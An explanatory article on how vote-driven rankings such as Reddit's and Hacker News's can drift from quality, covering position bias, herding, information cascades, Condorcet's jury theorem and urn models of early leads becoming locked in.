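# Do crowd-voted rankings still track quality when votes feed back into the ranking?

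## How votes become rankings and what a correct ranking would be

A crowd-voted ranking is a list that a website orders by counting its users' votes. Reddit and Hacker News rank links this way, question-and-answer sites rank answers, and shops and music services rank products and songs by ratings or downloads. The order helps readers find good items in a collection too large to look through. The same readers then cast the next votes while looking at a list that earlier votes have arranged. Whether the list still tracks quality depends partly on the arithmetic that turns votes into a ranking and partly on how quality is defined.

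Suppose a question has two answers on a site that sorts answers by total votes. A mediocre answer appears in the morning, and a better one appears in the afternoon, when the early answer leads by four votes to one. Among people who read each answer, 20% would upvote the early one and 30% would upvote the late one. These percentages reflect private information, which is what voters know or judge about an item before they see anyone else's vote.

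The early answer has the higher score (the displayed total of votes so far), so it has the higher position in the list. When a hundred readers arrive, all of them see the early answer, and on average 20 upvote it. Only 40 scroll down to the late answer, and 12 of those upvote it. The late answer has a higher approval rate, 30% against 20%, but less exposure (the number of people who see an item). The scores are now 24 and 13, so the early answer's lead has grown from three votes to eleven, and the next hundred readers see the two answers in the same order.

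Nobody in this example voted badly. The late answer would gain on the early one only if more than two thirds of readers reached it, since 30% of 67 readers is about 20 votes. If fewer did, the early answer's lead would grow. In some mathematical models, an undeserved early lead never closes.

### Position, displayed score and the choice to vote

So far we have considered only the effect of position. Search engine researchers describe this effect with a simple formula, which Stoddard (2015) applied to voting in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*. The chance that a user clicks on an item is the chance that the user looks at that position, multiplied by the chance that someone who looks will click. The two answers above fit this formula exactly if votes replace clicks. However, a site's public data show votes but not looks. Neither a reader who considered an article and moved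 on nor one who never scrolled that far leaves any trace, so a low score may mean that the article is poor or that readers didn't see it.

Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect on a live site in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*. They recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, Reddit's site-wide list of trending posts, every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023, and compared posts that had just climbed with similar posts that had not. A climb of at least one place raised the rate of new comments by about 8%. In the reverse direction, a post with more than 11 new comments in ten minutes had roughly 11% better odds of moving up. The study therefore found evidence for both halves of a feedback loop, although it measured comments rather than votes, and matching posts after the fact cannot rule out every hidden difference between them.

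The displayed score can also influence people who see every item. A voter who would have preferred the late answer may notice the four votes to one and defer to them. Voting with the displayed score rather than on one's own judgement is called herding. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) measured a similar effect in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contains. Both answers were visible, one above the other, in random order. With no label, people chose the top answer 52% of the time. Another group was told that the top answer was more popular and chose it 59% of the time, although the label carried no information.

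The 52% came from people who had seen both answers, so unequal exposure cannot explain even this slight preference for the top one. Position bias, the tendency to look at or choose items near the top regardless of their quality, therefore involves a little more than failing to scroll down.

Herding makes it harder for the late answer to catch up. If, to use invented figures, the visible lead raises the early answer's approval from 20% to 25% and lowers the late answer's from 30% to 27%, the late answer still has the higher approval rate. But the share of readers who must read it for it to gain on the early answer rises from two thirds to about 93%.

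Because voting is optional, position and score can change who votes as well as how people vote. Readers who scroll to the bottom of a page may be more patient or more expert than readers who stop at the top. Someone may not bother to vote for a favourite that is already far ahead, or may vote precisely because a bad answer is far ahead. The net effect is hard to predict, but voters are plainly not a random sample of readers. In Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* (December 2025), chief executive Steve Huffman acknowledged that r/popular in theory shows what is most popular on Reddit but really shows what the site's most active users like, "which is not the same thing". His remark is about who votes in general and does not establish that the displayed ranking caused the imbalance.

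### Two formulas, and how much of them survives

Sites that rank news cannot simply sort by total votes, because yesterday's stories would sit on top for ever. They discount votes by age. Stoddard set out the rules that Reddit and Hacker News, a forum for programmers, had published by 2015. Within one of Reddit's communities, each post received a ranking value of

log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes) / 750

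and the site listed posts from the highest value to the lowest. The logarithm is to base 10, as the code that Coderwall reproduces makes clear, and 750 minutes is 12.5 hours. A post with 100 net votes that is 12.5 hours old has the value 2 − 1 = 1. A brand-new post with 10 net votes has the value 1 − 0 = 1, and the two tie. Ten times the net votes offsets 12.5 hours of age, whatever the numbers one starts from. *The window of virality on Reddit* (2014) draws the practical consequence: a 12-hour-old post needs roughly three times the score of a 6-hour-old one to rank level with it.

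The logarithm makes early votes count far more than later ones. Going from 1 net vote to 10 helps a post as much as going from 10 to 100. The three-vote lead in the opening example is worth about seven and a half hours of age when the posts have four net votes and one, but less than ten minutes when they have 103 and 100. A couple of friends or rivals can therefore matter a good deal in a post's first minutes. In the published code, a post with equal upvotes and downvotes gets no credit for being recent and ranks behind every post with a positive total, however old. A post with more downvotes than upvotes ranks lower still, because the code subtracts that credit instead of adding it.

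Hacker News used a ratio:

(votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Readers there can upvote stories but not downvote them. A story with one vote scores zero however new it is. To rank higher, it needs a second vote, perhaps from someone browsing the separate chronological page of new submissions. The exponent on time is larger than the exponent on votes, so every story sinks eventually. The two rules differ in when age starts to count heavily against an item. The table gives the votes that an older item needs to tie with a one-hour-old item that has ten.

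| Age of the item | Net votes needed, Reddit formula | Votes needed, Hacker News formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 25 | 83 |
| 12 hours | 76 | 289 |
| 24 hours | 692 | 1,161 |
| 48 hours | about 57,500 | about 5,050 |

Hacker News's rule discounts a post for age more heavily than Reddit's does until the post is a little over a day old. After that, Reddit's exponential discount is larger, and no ordinary post keeps a high rank.

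Neither formula ever fully determined rankings. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009), which worked from source code that Hacker News had released, already mentioned extra penalties. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) described some of them, including a severe one for "controversial" stories once they pass 40 comments. Hacker News's basic algorithm still divides points by a power of the time since submission, according to the site's FAQ, but user flags, anti-abuse software, the demotion of overheated discussions, weights on accounts and sites, and moderators also affect rank. The FAQ gives no exponents, so 0.8 and 1.8 are best read as historical values.

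Reddit has moved much further. It archived its public code in 2017, according to an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit's Main Code Is No Longer Open Source*, and outsiders have had no updated formula to inspect since. Chan and colleagues had to infer the ingredients of the proprietary r/popular ranking from its behaviour. Recent votes and comments were associated with a longer stay near the top. A higher total score was associated with a shorter stay when age and recent activity were held constant, though they suspect that factors outside their model explain part of that. A rule based only on score and age would not obviously produce this pattern.

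Reddit is replacing its shared front page with personalised feeds. It switched the home feed's "Best" sort to machine learning tuned to each user, Social Media Today reported, but left sorts such as "Hot" unchanged at the time. Adweek reported that Reddit then removed the home feed's sort controls and made Best the default. In December 2025 Huffman announced that r/popular would stop being a default feed, as The Express Tribune reported in *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). Reddit dropped the site-wide r/all feed in April 2026, except on the old version of the site, according to Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform*. By October, the home page was split into a "For You" feed with personalised recommendations and a "Following" feed of communities the user has joined, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's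 book*.

The feedback loop between votes and a common ranking occurs in lists that readers share, such as the front page of Hacker News, the answers under a question or a bestseller chart. Personalised feeds also have feedback, but an item in one has no single position that everybody sees. Most of the evidence from Reddit dates from the years when its lists were shared.

### Two yardsticks of quality

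A ranking that discounts age deliberately puts a decent new story above a very good old one, so its order at any given moment is not meant to reflect merit. To test whether votes tracked quality on such a site, Stoddard instead compares each article's quality with its final score, which still requires a definition of quality.

Stoddard defines an article's quality as the total score it would have received if the site had ranked articles at random and hidden all signs of what other users thought. This is independent-vote quality. Position bias remains under random order, but the good and bad positions are spread evenly over all the articles, and hiding the scores keeps voters from following one another. The definition suits matters of taste, where there is little more to know than the public's considered opinion. Its weakness is that neither Reddit nor Hacker News ever held such a vote, so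 researchers must estimate the result from the biased votes that people did cast, as Stoddard did to test live rankings.

External quality is quality measured without votes, such as whether an answer is correct or how much readers learn from it. Votes are only a means of identifying it, and they can fail even without feedback. Suppose a picture has 1,000 dots, but most people see about 600. If they must choose between 650 and 950, most will choose 650 because it is nearer to what they saw, although 950 is more accurate. Adding more independent voters would only make the wrong result more certain. Burghardt and colleagues note that biases people share do not necessarily cancel in a large sample. In their experiment, the median guess could differ from the truth, although it usually had the right order of magnitude. They mostly judged an answer by its distance from the average of people's unaided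 guesses, which is closer to the independent-vote yardstick. When they repeated the analysis using distance from the correct value, the results were qualitatively similar. This suggests that the two yardsticks can agree well enough on questions where the crowd is roughly right.

Votes can also differ from measured quality because voters want something the measure doesn't record. For example, a reader may upvote a headline from an unreliable paper because it is funny, and be right that it is. Moehring's study of Reddit's news feed measured quality by publishers' credibility. It found that changing the algorithm could give high-credibility publishers a gain of 6.8 percentage points for a 2.0% loss of engagement. The loss is small, but it means that the most engaging selection was not the most credible one.

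Feedback may therefore make a ranking worse by one standard and better by the other. If the first people to vote on a medical answer happen to be doctors, later voters who copy them will move the result closer to the truth but further from how the public would have voted independently.

### The right order and the right gaps

Whichever measure of quality is used, a ranking can put items in the right order and still badly misstate the distances between them. Suppose three songs would receive 50, 45 and 10 votes from an independent crowd but end up with 900, 60 and 12 on the live site. The order is correct, but the displayed scores make the first song look fifteen times as good as the second, when the independent crowd barely preferred it. The opposite error is milder. If the final scores were 48, 50 and 10, the top two songs would swap places, but a listener who trusted the list would still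 get a song almost as good as the best one.

Whether errors in the order or in the gaps matter more depends on how the ranking is used. Someone who wants one good answer needs a sound order near the top and can ignore the numbers. The gaps matter to a musician whose income follows downloads, and to a shopper who reads a tenfold difference in ratings as a tenfold difference in popularity with people like herself. Studies often report a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the gaps. The three songs at 900, 60 and 12 would have a perfect rank correlation because their order is right. Stoddard used this statistic on Reddit and Hacker News, and also observed that articles of similar quality could finish with very different scores.

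## What independent votes pool and what is lost when voters see earlier votes

The case for trusting a vote count goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct by an external measure of quality. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and decides independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. From these assumptions, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that groups become more accurate as they grow, that a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

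If each independent voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. Adding voters lowers accuracy when each is right only 40% of the time. The majority of 11 is then right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. The new voters then correct a wrong result if both are right, or overturn a correct one if both are wrong. If each voter is right with probability p, the correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the error, or 1.5 times when p is 0.6. Each added pair therefore makes the majority slightly more likely to be right.

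Someone looking at a finished count can use the same ratio. If the two options were equally likely to be correct at the outset, each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin d matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the leading option is correct as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). An option that leads by three votes is correct 77% of the time, whether the count is 7 to 4 or 103 to 100. This supports displaying net scores, but it depends on knowing p, which nobody does on a real site, and a count of 103 to 100 suggests that voters can barely tell the options apart.

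### From two options to a ranked list

A site with many items can apply the same idea to upvote rates. Suppose it shows each item to a random sample of readers, hides the scores, and divides each item's upvotes by the number of readers who saw it. As the sample grows, this rate approaches the share of all readers who would upvote the item without seeing its score, which is a form of independent-vote quality.

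How many votes this takes depends on the gap between items. In the opening example, 30% of readers would upvote one answer and 20% would upvote the other. With 100 random readers each, the better answer gets more upvotes about 95% of the time. Telling 30% from 29% with the same reliability takes about 11,000 readers each, because a gap one tenth the size requires roughly a hundred times the sample. Even independent votes would therefore separate good items from bad ones long before they put items of similar quality in the right order.

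Dividing an item's votes by its number of readers corrects for unequal exposure only if each item has a similar mix of readers. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each gets an upvote from 10% of the casual readers and 40% of the enthusiasts who read it. Half of the visitors are enthusiasts. Everybody reads the top answer, but only enthusiasts scroll down to the other. The top answer gets a rate of 25% and the lower one 40%. More visitors would make both rates more precise but would not reduce the difference between them.

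Theorists have extended Condorcet's result to several options. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a version by Karge and colleagues in which voters may approve more than one option, differ in competence and partly follow an opinion leader. An option's score is the number of voters who approve it, much as on an upvote site. However, the aim is still to find one true answer, so a theorem of this kind does not guarantee the order of the other items. It also does not cover voters who see only the top of the list.

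*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews results showing that, as a crowd of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right even if the voters differ in competence, as long as their average accuracy is above one half. In small groups, weak voters can make the majority less accurate. A majority of three voters who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time, and adding two voters who guess at random lowers this to 82.4%.

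The assumption that voters are better than chance needs its own evidence. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that, with no prior reason to expect competence, the theorem's conclusion is very unlikely to hold for unweighted votes. This result concerns what can be assumed before checking the voters' record, so a site can answer it if its voters have a good record on checkable questions.

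### What correlation costs

Independence is harder to defend on a site that shows people earlier votes. Its loss has a price that one can calculate. Among n independent voters, the number of correct votes has a variance (the average squared deviation from its mean) of np(1 − p). If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance rises to np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out. Dividing n by the last factor gives the effective number of votes:

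n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is how many independent votes would give an equally noisy average.

| Votes cast | Effective votes, ρ = 0.001 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.01 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10.0 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

If the correlation between votes is ρ, any number of votes is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 votes are worth about 10 independent votes, and a million are worth hardly any more.

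Votes can be correlated even when voters don't see each other's votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI language models separately label 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared each label with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the formula above, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People who learned a subject from the same textbook could also share mistakes.

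The effective number of votes measures noise, which alone does not determine how often the majority is right. Braha and de Aguiar cite work by Kaniovski showing that crowds with the same pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracies. In each of the following three large hypothetical crowds, voters are right 60% of the time and any two votes have a correlation of 0.1.

- **Occasional copying.** On nine questions out of ten, people vote independently. On the tenth, everybody copies one person. The majority is right about 96% of the time.
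- **Uneven questions.** Nobody copies, but some questions mislead people. The share of voters who are right varies from question to question, in a bell curve around 60% with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. The share falls below half on about a quarter of questions, so the majority is right about 74% of the time.
- **A constant leader.** On every question, each voter has a 32% chance of copying the same leader. When the leader is wrong, only about 41% of voters are right. The majority is therefore right exactly when the leader is, 60% of the time.

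A leader with less influence would do no harm to a large crowd. If fewer than one voter in six copied the leader, most of the crowd would still vote correctly when the leader was wrong, because five sixths of 60% is 50%. If more than one in six copied, the majority in a large crowd would simply match the leader's opinion. A modest amount of copying can therefore be harmless or decisive, depending on how often people who judge for themselves are right.

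Braha and de Aguiar also describe Pivato's more hopeful result that large crowds can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks as the crowd grows, as it may when people influence only their neighbours. A score displayed to every visitor is unlikely to meet this condition, because it influences new voters as easily as earlier ones.

### A bias that everybody shares

More votes cannot remove an error that all voters share, as the undercounted dots showed. Suppose each reviewer's rating equals a product's true quality plus a shared bias b and an independent personal error with variance σ². The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, and adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. If attractive packaging adds half a star to everyone's rating, and personal errors have a standard deviation of one star, the typical error of the average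 is 0.51 stars with 100 reviewers and 0.50 with 10,000.

If quality is measured by independent votes, the public's liking for a product's packaging counts as part of its quality. Detecting this bias requires an external measure, such as how long the product lasts.

### Copying that starts among the voters

Voters can make correlated mistakes without a leader or a shared bias if they copy one another. Braha and de Aguiar analyse a model in which voters start with no reliable private information and repeatedly copy people they meet, including a few committed people who never change their minds. Suppose two committed people support the right option and one supports the wrong one. If each voter consulted one of the three at random, each would be right two thirds of the time, and the majority of a large crowd would almost certainly be right. If voters also copy each other, each is still right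 two thirds of the time, but the majority is right only 75% of the time. Copying introduces a correlation of 0.25 between votes, so the crowd is worth at most four independent votes.

These voters imitate mechanically. In an information cascade, by contrast, people reason perfectly but still choose to ignore their private information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this can happen when people act in sequence.

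Their model is easy to apply to votes. An answer is equally likely to be good or bad. Voters arrive one at a time, must vote up or down, and want their own vote to be right. Each voter's private information is correct 70% of the time. Voters see every earlier vote in order, but not the information behind it. A voter who thinks good and bad are equally likely tosses a coin. Suppose the answer is good.

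The first voter has only private information to follow and votes up with probability 70%. Every later voter can infer that information from the vote.

After an upvote, the second voter also votes up if their private information is favourable. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels the evidence from the first vote, and the voter flips a coin. The chance of a second upvote is therefore 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 85%. The chance that both votes are up is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. By the same reasoning, the chance that both are down is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%, and the votes are split in the remaining 21% of cases.

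After two upvotes, the third voter has good evidence from the first vote and weaker evidence from the second, which may have been decided by a coin flip. Together they make it 75% likely that the answer is good. Unfavourable private information lowers this to 57%, which is still above half, so the third voter votes up regardless. Because that vote reveals nothing about the third voter's private information, the fourth voter and everyone after are in the same position and also vote up.

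If the first two votes are split, they cancel out. The third voter then faces the same decision as the first, and the process starts again. Sooner or later a pair of matching votes starts a cascade, and the chance that it is the wrong one is

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 24.7%

When a thousand rational voters each see the earlier votes, the crowd ends up right 75.3% of the time, only slightly more often than one person deciding alone. Otherwise it settles permanently on the wrong verdict. Three people voting independently would have a correct majority 78.4% of the time.

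The exact figure depends on how voters break ties. If the second voter always followed private information instead of tossing a coin, the wrong cascade would occur 15.5% of the time. This is also the chance that a two-vote lead among independent votes is wrong, because the cascade would then contain only two votes of evidence. Under either rule, a score of 1,000 to 0 may hold no more information than the first two votes.

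### How easily a cascade breaks

Cascades in this model last for ever if no new information arrives, but a little new evidence can end them because voters know that a long run of votes rests on very little information. Suppose that, after many upvotes in a row, the site publishes one unfavourable expert opinion that is right 70% of the time. Based on all the public evidence, the answer is now only 57% likely to be good. The next voter with unfavourable private information will vote down, ending the cascade.

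For the same reason, slightly better information can make the crowd less accurate. If everyone knows that the first voter's information is 71% accurate while everyone else's is 70% accurate, the second voter defers to the first even when their own information points the other way, and so do all later voters. The crowd is then right 71% of the time instead of 75.3%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a general form of this example and describes a traditional remedy. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones, whereas a site that puts a well-known user's verdict first lets later voters follow it.

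Actual readers may reason less carefully than the model's voters, but inaccurate early votes could still mislead them. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,000 questions in which groups that saw a running consensus did not recover from inaccurate starts.

### Private information of unlimited strength

Permanent mistakes require a limit on how convincing private information can be. Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that a sequence of rational people eventually learns the truth if and only if private signals are unbounded, meaning that some people may receive evidence arbitrarily close to conclusive. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain the proof in their 2021 survey. With bounded signals, the public evidence can become stronger than anything one person could know privately, and from then on people may ignore their own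 information. With unbounded signals, there is always some chance that the next person knows enough to go against the crowd, so a run of agreement is informative.

The condition concerns the strongest evidence anyone could have, not the average. If private evidence in one population never favours either option by more than 3 to 1, and in another it occasionally reaches 99 to 1, 999 to 1 and beyond, only the second population is certain to correct every mistake. On a question-and-answer site, such strong evidence could come from the rare specialist who knows for certain that a popular answer is wrong, provided that the specialist visits the page and votes.

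Learning can also be so slow that an observer could not distinguish it from a permanent mistake. The result also fails if obtaining private information takes even a small fixed amount of effort. In the simple cascade model, the second voter then copies the first, because one more piece of information could never make copying the worse choice. Everyone else copies too, so the crowd knows only what its first member knew. Reading a long answer carefully takes this kind of effort, and voters can avoid it by relying on the displayed score.

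### Richer records than a bare choice

Voters could avoid cascades if they saw what earlier voters knew instead of just how they voted. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the two cases in their 1992 paper. If private information becomes public, even people who follow the crowd add to what everyone knows, and enough contrary evidence eventually reverses a mistake. Partial disclosure may not be enough. In a version described in the 2021 survey, each person sees all earlier choices but only the previous person's private information, and wrong cascades can still last forever.

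A finer rating scale can reveal some of what an up-or-down vote hides. The survey describes a model in which the truth is either 0 or 1, people choose a number in that range, and their loss is the square of their distance from the truth. Suppose each person has private information that is right 70% of the time, and the only choices are 0, ½ and 1. The first person picks ½ whatever their information is, because that guarantees a loss of 0.25, while following the information has an expected loss of 0.3. Everyone else then does the same, so nobody learns anything from the ratings. With five choices, people's ratings begin to reveal what they know, and the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

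When private information is right only 51% of the time, people cluster in or near the middle of the scale, and going from three choices to 49 brings no improvement. So a five-star scale might carry much more information than a thumbs-up or no more, depending on how much the raters know.

More choices do not help if the reward for being exactly right is large enough. In Banerjee's 1992 model, people may choose any point on a line, but only one point earns a reward. Someone who thinks a predecessor may have found it gains nothing by choosing a point nearby, so people copy the exact choice and can all settle on the wrong point.

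Many sites reveal less than these models assume. A total hides the order of votes, and a site with only upvotes also hides how many people looked and declined. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only the number of earlier adoptions and don't know how many people came before them. A cascade can then favour adoption but not rejection, because a low count might mean that few people have arrived. Herrera and Hörner showed that this changes if people know roughly when they arrived, since a low count suggests to late arrivals that many others declined. Readers may similarly infer that many people saw an old post with three upvotes and declined to vote for it, even if almost nobody saw it.

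Hiding the order of votes can also hide which voters knew most. Suppose two tourists choose a restaurant, and then a local who knows it well refuses to go in. A fourth person who could tell them apart would follow the local over the two tourists. Callander and Hörner found conditions under which it is rational to follow the minority even without knowing who is local, because a well-informed person is more likely to have gone against the others. A ranking by total votes cannot use this inference.

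### Voters who act independently

A few people who vote without looking at the score can eventually overturn a wrong cascade, because their votes keep revealing private information after the others have started copying. This only works if the people who do look have a fair idea of how many others are copying. The 2021 survey describes the possibilities in a model by Bohren.

If voters underestimate copying, they treat a long run of matching votes as a large body of independent evidence. They can become more and more certain of something false, and the mistake gets harder to reverse over time, unlike mistakes in the original model, which are easy to reverse. If voters overestimate copying, they dismiss long runs too easily, and opinion swings back and forth indefinitely. The crowd reliably reaches the truth only when voters are roughly right about how much copying there is. A reader who takes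 a score of 500 to mean 500 separate judgements is underestimating copying, and displaying the total does nothing to prevent this.

A site can also make early votes independent by hiding scores for a while. Both 1992 papers led to this suggestion in some form, because later people have more to learn from when the first few can't see one another's choices. If the first 11 voters in the cascade example voted without seeing any score, their majority would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the whole sequence when everyone sees earlier votes. The early voters would be slightly worse off because they couldn't learn from each other.

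Overconfidence can have a similar effect. If people trust their own judgement slightly more than they should, they copy earlier voters less and reveal more of their own information. They may be worse off for it, but later voters benefit.

### Learning from people who chose to buy

Unlike voters in a cascade model, reviewers have usually tried the product, so their reviews may correct a mistaken reputation. But reviewers are not a random sample, because they chose to buy the product, often expecting to like it, and then chose to write about it.

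Suppose the 30% of people who are horror fans would give a horror film five stars and the other 70% would give it two. A random audience would give it an average of 2.9. If only fans see it, its average is 5. If that score then attracts other people, they give it two stars and the average falls, although the film has not changed. A reader who knew which people had reviewed the film and how tastes differ could correct for this, but the average does not show either, even after a thousand more reviews from fans.

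Selection also affects which products continue to receive reviews. In a simple example, a good product pleases 70% of its buyers and a bad one 30%. Every buyer posts an honest review, and people stop buying once negative reviews outnumber positive ones by two. A bad product is certain to reach that point eventually, and a good product reaches it with probability (3/7)², or about 18%. In this example, new buyers eventually correct undeserved praise, but undeserved criticism can be permanent because it stops the purchases that would lead to new reviews.

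The same thing can happen to an option that nobody has criticised. In a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, which the 2021 survey describes, one option has a payoff of either 1 or −1 and another has a payoff of either 2 or −2. Anyone who tries an option reveals its payoff to everybody. If early private information favours the first option and its payoff turns out to be 1, people may keep choosing it and never discover that the other has a payoff of 2, even though every report about the first is accurate.

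According to the survey, Le, Subramanian and Berry found that more precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely. Better reviews help each reader directly, but they also lead readers to stop using their own information sooner, so later readers have less to learn from.

### Where cascade models fit ranked lists badly

In the basic cascade model everybody must choose, so a cascade looks like unanimity. On a website, though, voting is optional, and someone whose private judgement conflicts with a high score may not vote at all. The score then continues to rise without anyone having voted against their own opinion.

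The model also fits clicks and purchases better than votes. People usually decide whether to open an article before they know much about it, and the score may be most of the information they have. By the time they vote, they may have read it and formed a firm opinion. A cascade could therefore determine what people read while their votes still mostly reflect their own opinions. In the dot-counting experiment described earlier, a false popularity label changed only a small share of choices, whereas in a full cascade everybody would have followed it.

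The model's voters also share one goal, which is to be right about a fact. Many real votes instead express taste, and one person's enjoyment of a song is only weak evidence that another person will enjoy it. Someone who upvotes a popular song may be following the score, or may just like what most people like.

Cascade models leave out position. They assume that each person considers the same option and sees the relevant history, whereas in a ranked list the winner of one round is easier to find in the next. In the opening example of the two answers, the worse answer's lead grew without any cascade. Hiding the scores would have changed nothing. A single expert opinion can break a cascade, but it would not have helped here if it had appeared beneath an answer that most readers never reached.

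## Models of early leads that become permanent in ranked lists

The opening example is a rich-get-richer process, in which an item gains faster because it is ahead. Models of these processes show when an undeserved lead disappears as more people vote (self-correction) and when it persists no matter how many people vote (lock-in).

The simplest of these models is the Pólya urn, which the mathematician George Pólya used to describe the spread of disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If each ball is a vote, each new voter copies the choice of a random earlier voter.

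The share of red balls always settles at a random value, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). One run may end at 23% red and another at 81%. In a fifth of runs, one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls.

The first few draws have the most influence on the final share. If 60% of the balls are red when the urn holds 10, the final share typically differs from 60% by about 15 percentage points. The difference is typically 5 points if the urn holds 100 balls, and 1.5 if it holds 1,000. Copying can't be detected from a single run, only by comparing it with a second run that ends differently. This is because the probability of any sequence of draws depends only on how many reds and blacks it contains, so the sequence looks just like independent votes on an item whose true support happened to equal the final share.

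A small change to the urn removes this randomness. In Bernard Friedman's version, each draw adds balls of both colours. Even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the share of red balls converges to exactly one half in every run. But convergence is so slow that, by the growth rate Pemantle gives for the lead, the number of balls must grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve the distance to 50%. A lead that provably disappears in the long run may therefore last through any number of votes a real crowd could cast.

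### The influence curve

In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) let the chance of adding a red ball be any function f(x) of the current share x of red balls. When the balls stand for people's choices, f is the influence curve, which gives the probability that the next person chooses an option when a share x of earlier people chose it.

The direction in which the share moves follows from simple arithmetic, which Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, sets out. If n people have chosen so far, nx of them chose the option. After one more choice, the expected number is nx + f(x), out of n + 1 people. The expected change in the share is therefore

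(f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

The influence curve plots the probability that the next person chooses an option against the option's current share. On the diagonal, the two are equal. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, the option attracts more than its current share of new choices, so its share tends to rise, and where the curve lies below, the share tends to fall. In the Pólya urn, the curve is the diagonal itself, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall and stays wherever early chance put it.

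Most curves cross the diagonal at a few separate points, and long-run shares settle at those where the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it. If a curve does this at 70%, for example, a share of 65% tends to rise towards 70% and a share of 75% tends to fall towards it. Where the curve instead passes from below to above, shares on either side move away from the crossing, and random variation eventually pushes the process off it.

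Hill and his co-authors proved this for continuous curves. The share always converges to a point where f(x) = x. If neither choice is ever certain, the share has some chance of settling at any such point where the curve's slope is less than 1, and no chance where the slope is greater than 1. A curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it. According to *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, whether the share can settle there depends on how quickly the curve nears the diagonal on the side from which the share approaches.

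In one of Pemantle's examples, each newcomer asks three randomly chosen predecessors which of two options they chose and follows the majority. If 60% of people have chosen an option so far, the newcomer chooses it with probability 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³, or 64.8%. The midpoint is an upward crossing because the probability of choosing an option is below its current share when that share is just under 50% and above it when the share is just over 50%. The leader's share therefore tends to grow, and one option's share eventually approaches 100% even if the two are equally good.

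Franchini describes a milder version in which newcomers follow the majority of the three with probability p and otherwise do the opposite. The outcome changes abruptly when p passes 5/6. If people follow the sampled majority 80% of the time, the two options always end up level. At 90%, one option ends up with about 85% of choices, and which one depends on chance. Two sites whose users differ only slightly in how much they conform could therefore produce quite different rankings.

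### When a worse option can keep its lead

In the models so far, the options have been equally good. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, examines what happens when one of two options is worse, meaning that no more than half of people would choose it if they knew nothing about earlier choices or if both options were equally popular. This definition of quality is a form of independent-vote quality.

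His condition for lock-in is that the worse option must reach a majority share at which the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as that share. Lock-in can therefore fail even when most people follow the crowd. If 80% of earlier people chose the worse option and the next person chooses it with probability 70%, most newcomers still follow the crowd, but the option's share falls.

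In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would naturally choose the worse option, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. A second group of the same size gives equal weight to its own preferences and to the crowd, so 55% of it chooses the worse option, halfway between 15% and 95%. This lowers the option's overall share to 75%. The third group sees that share, and only 45% of it chooses the worse option. The share continues to fall towards 15%.

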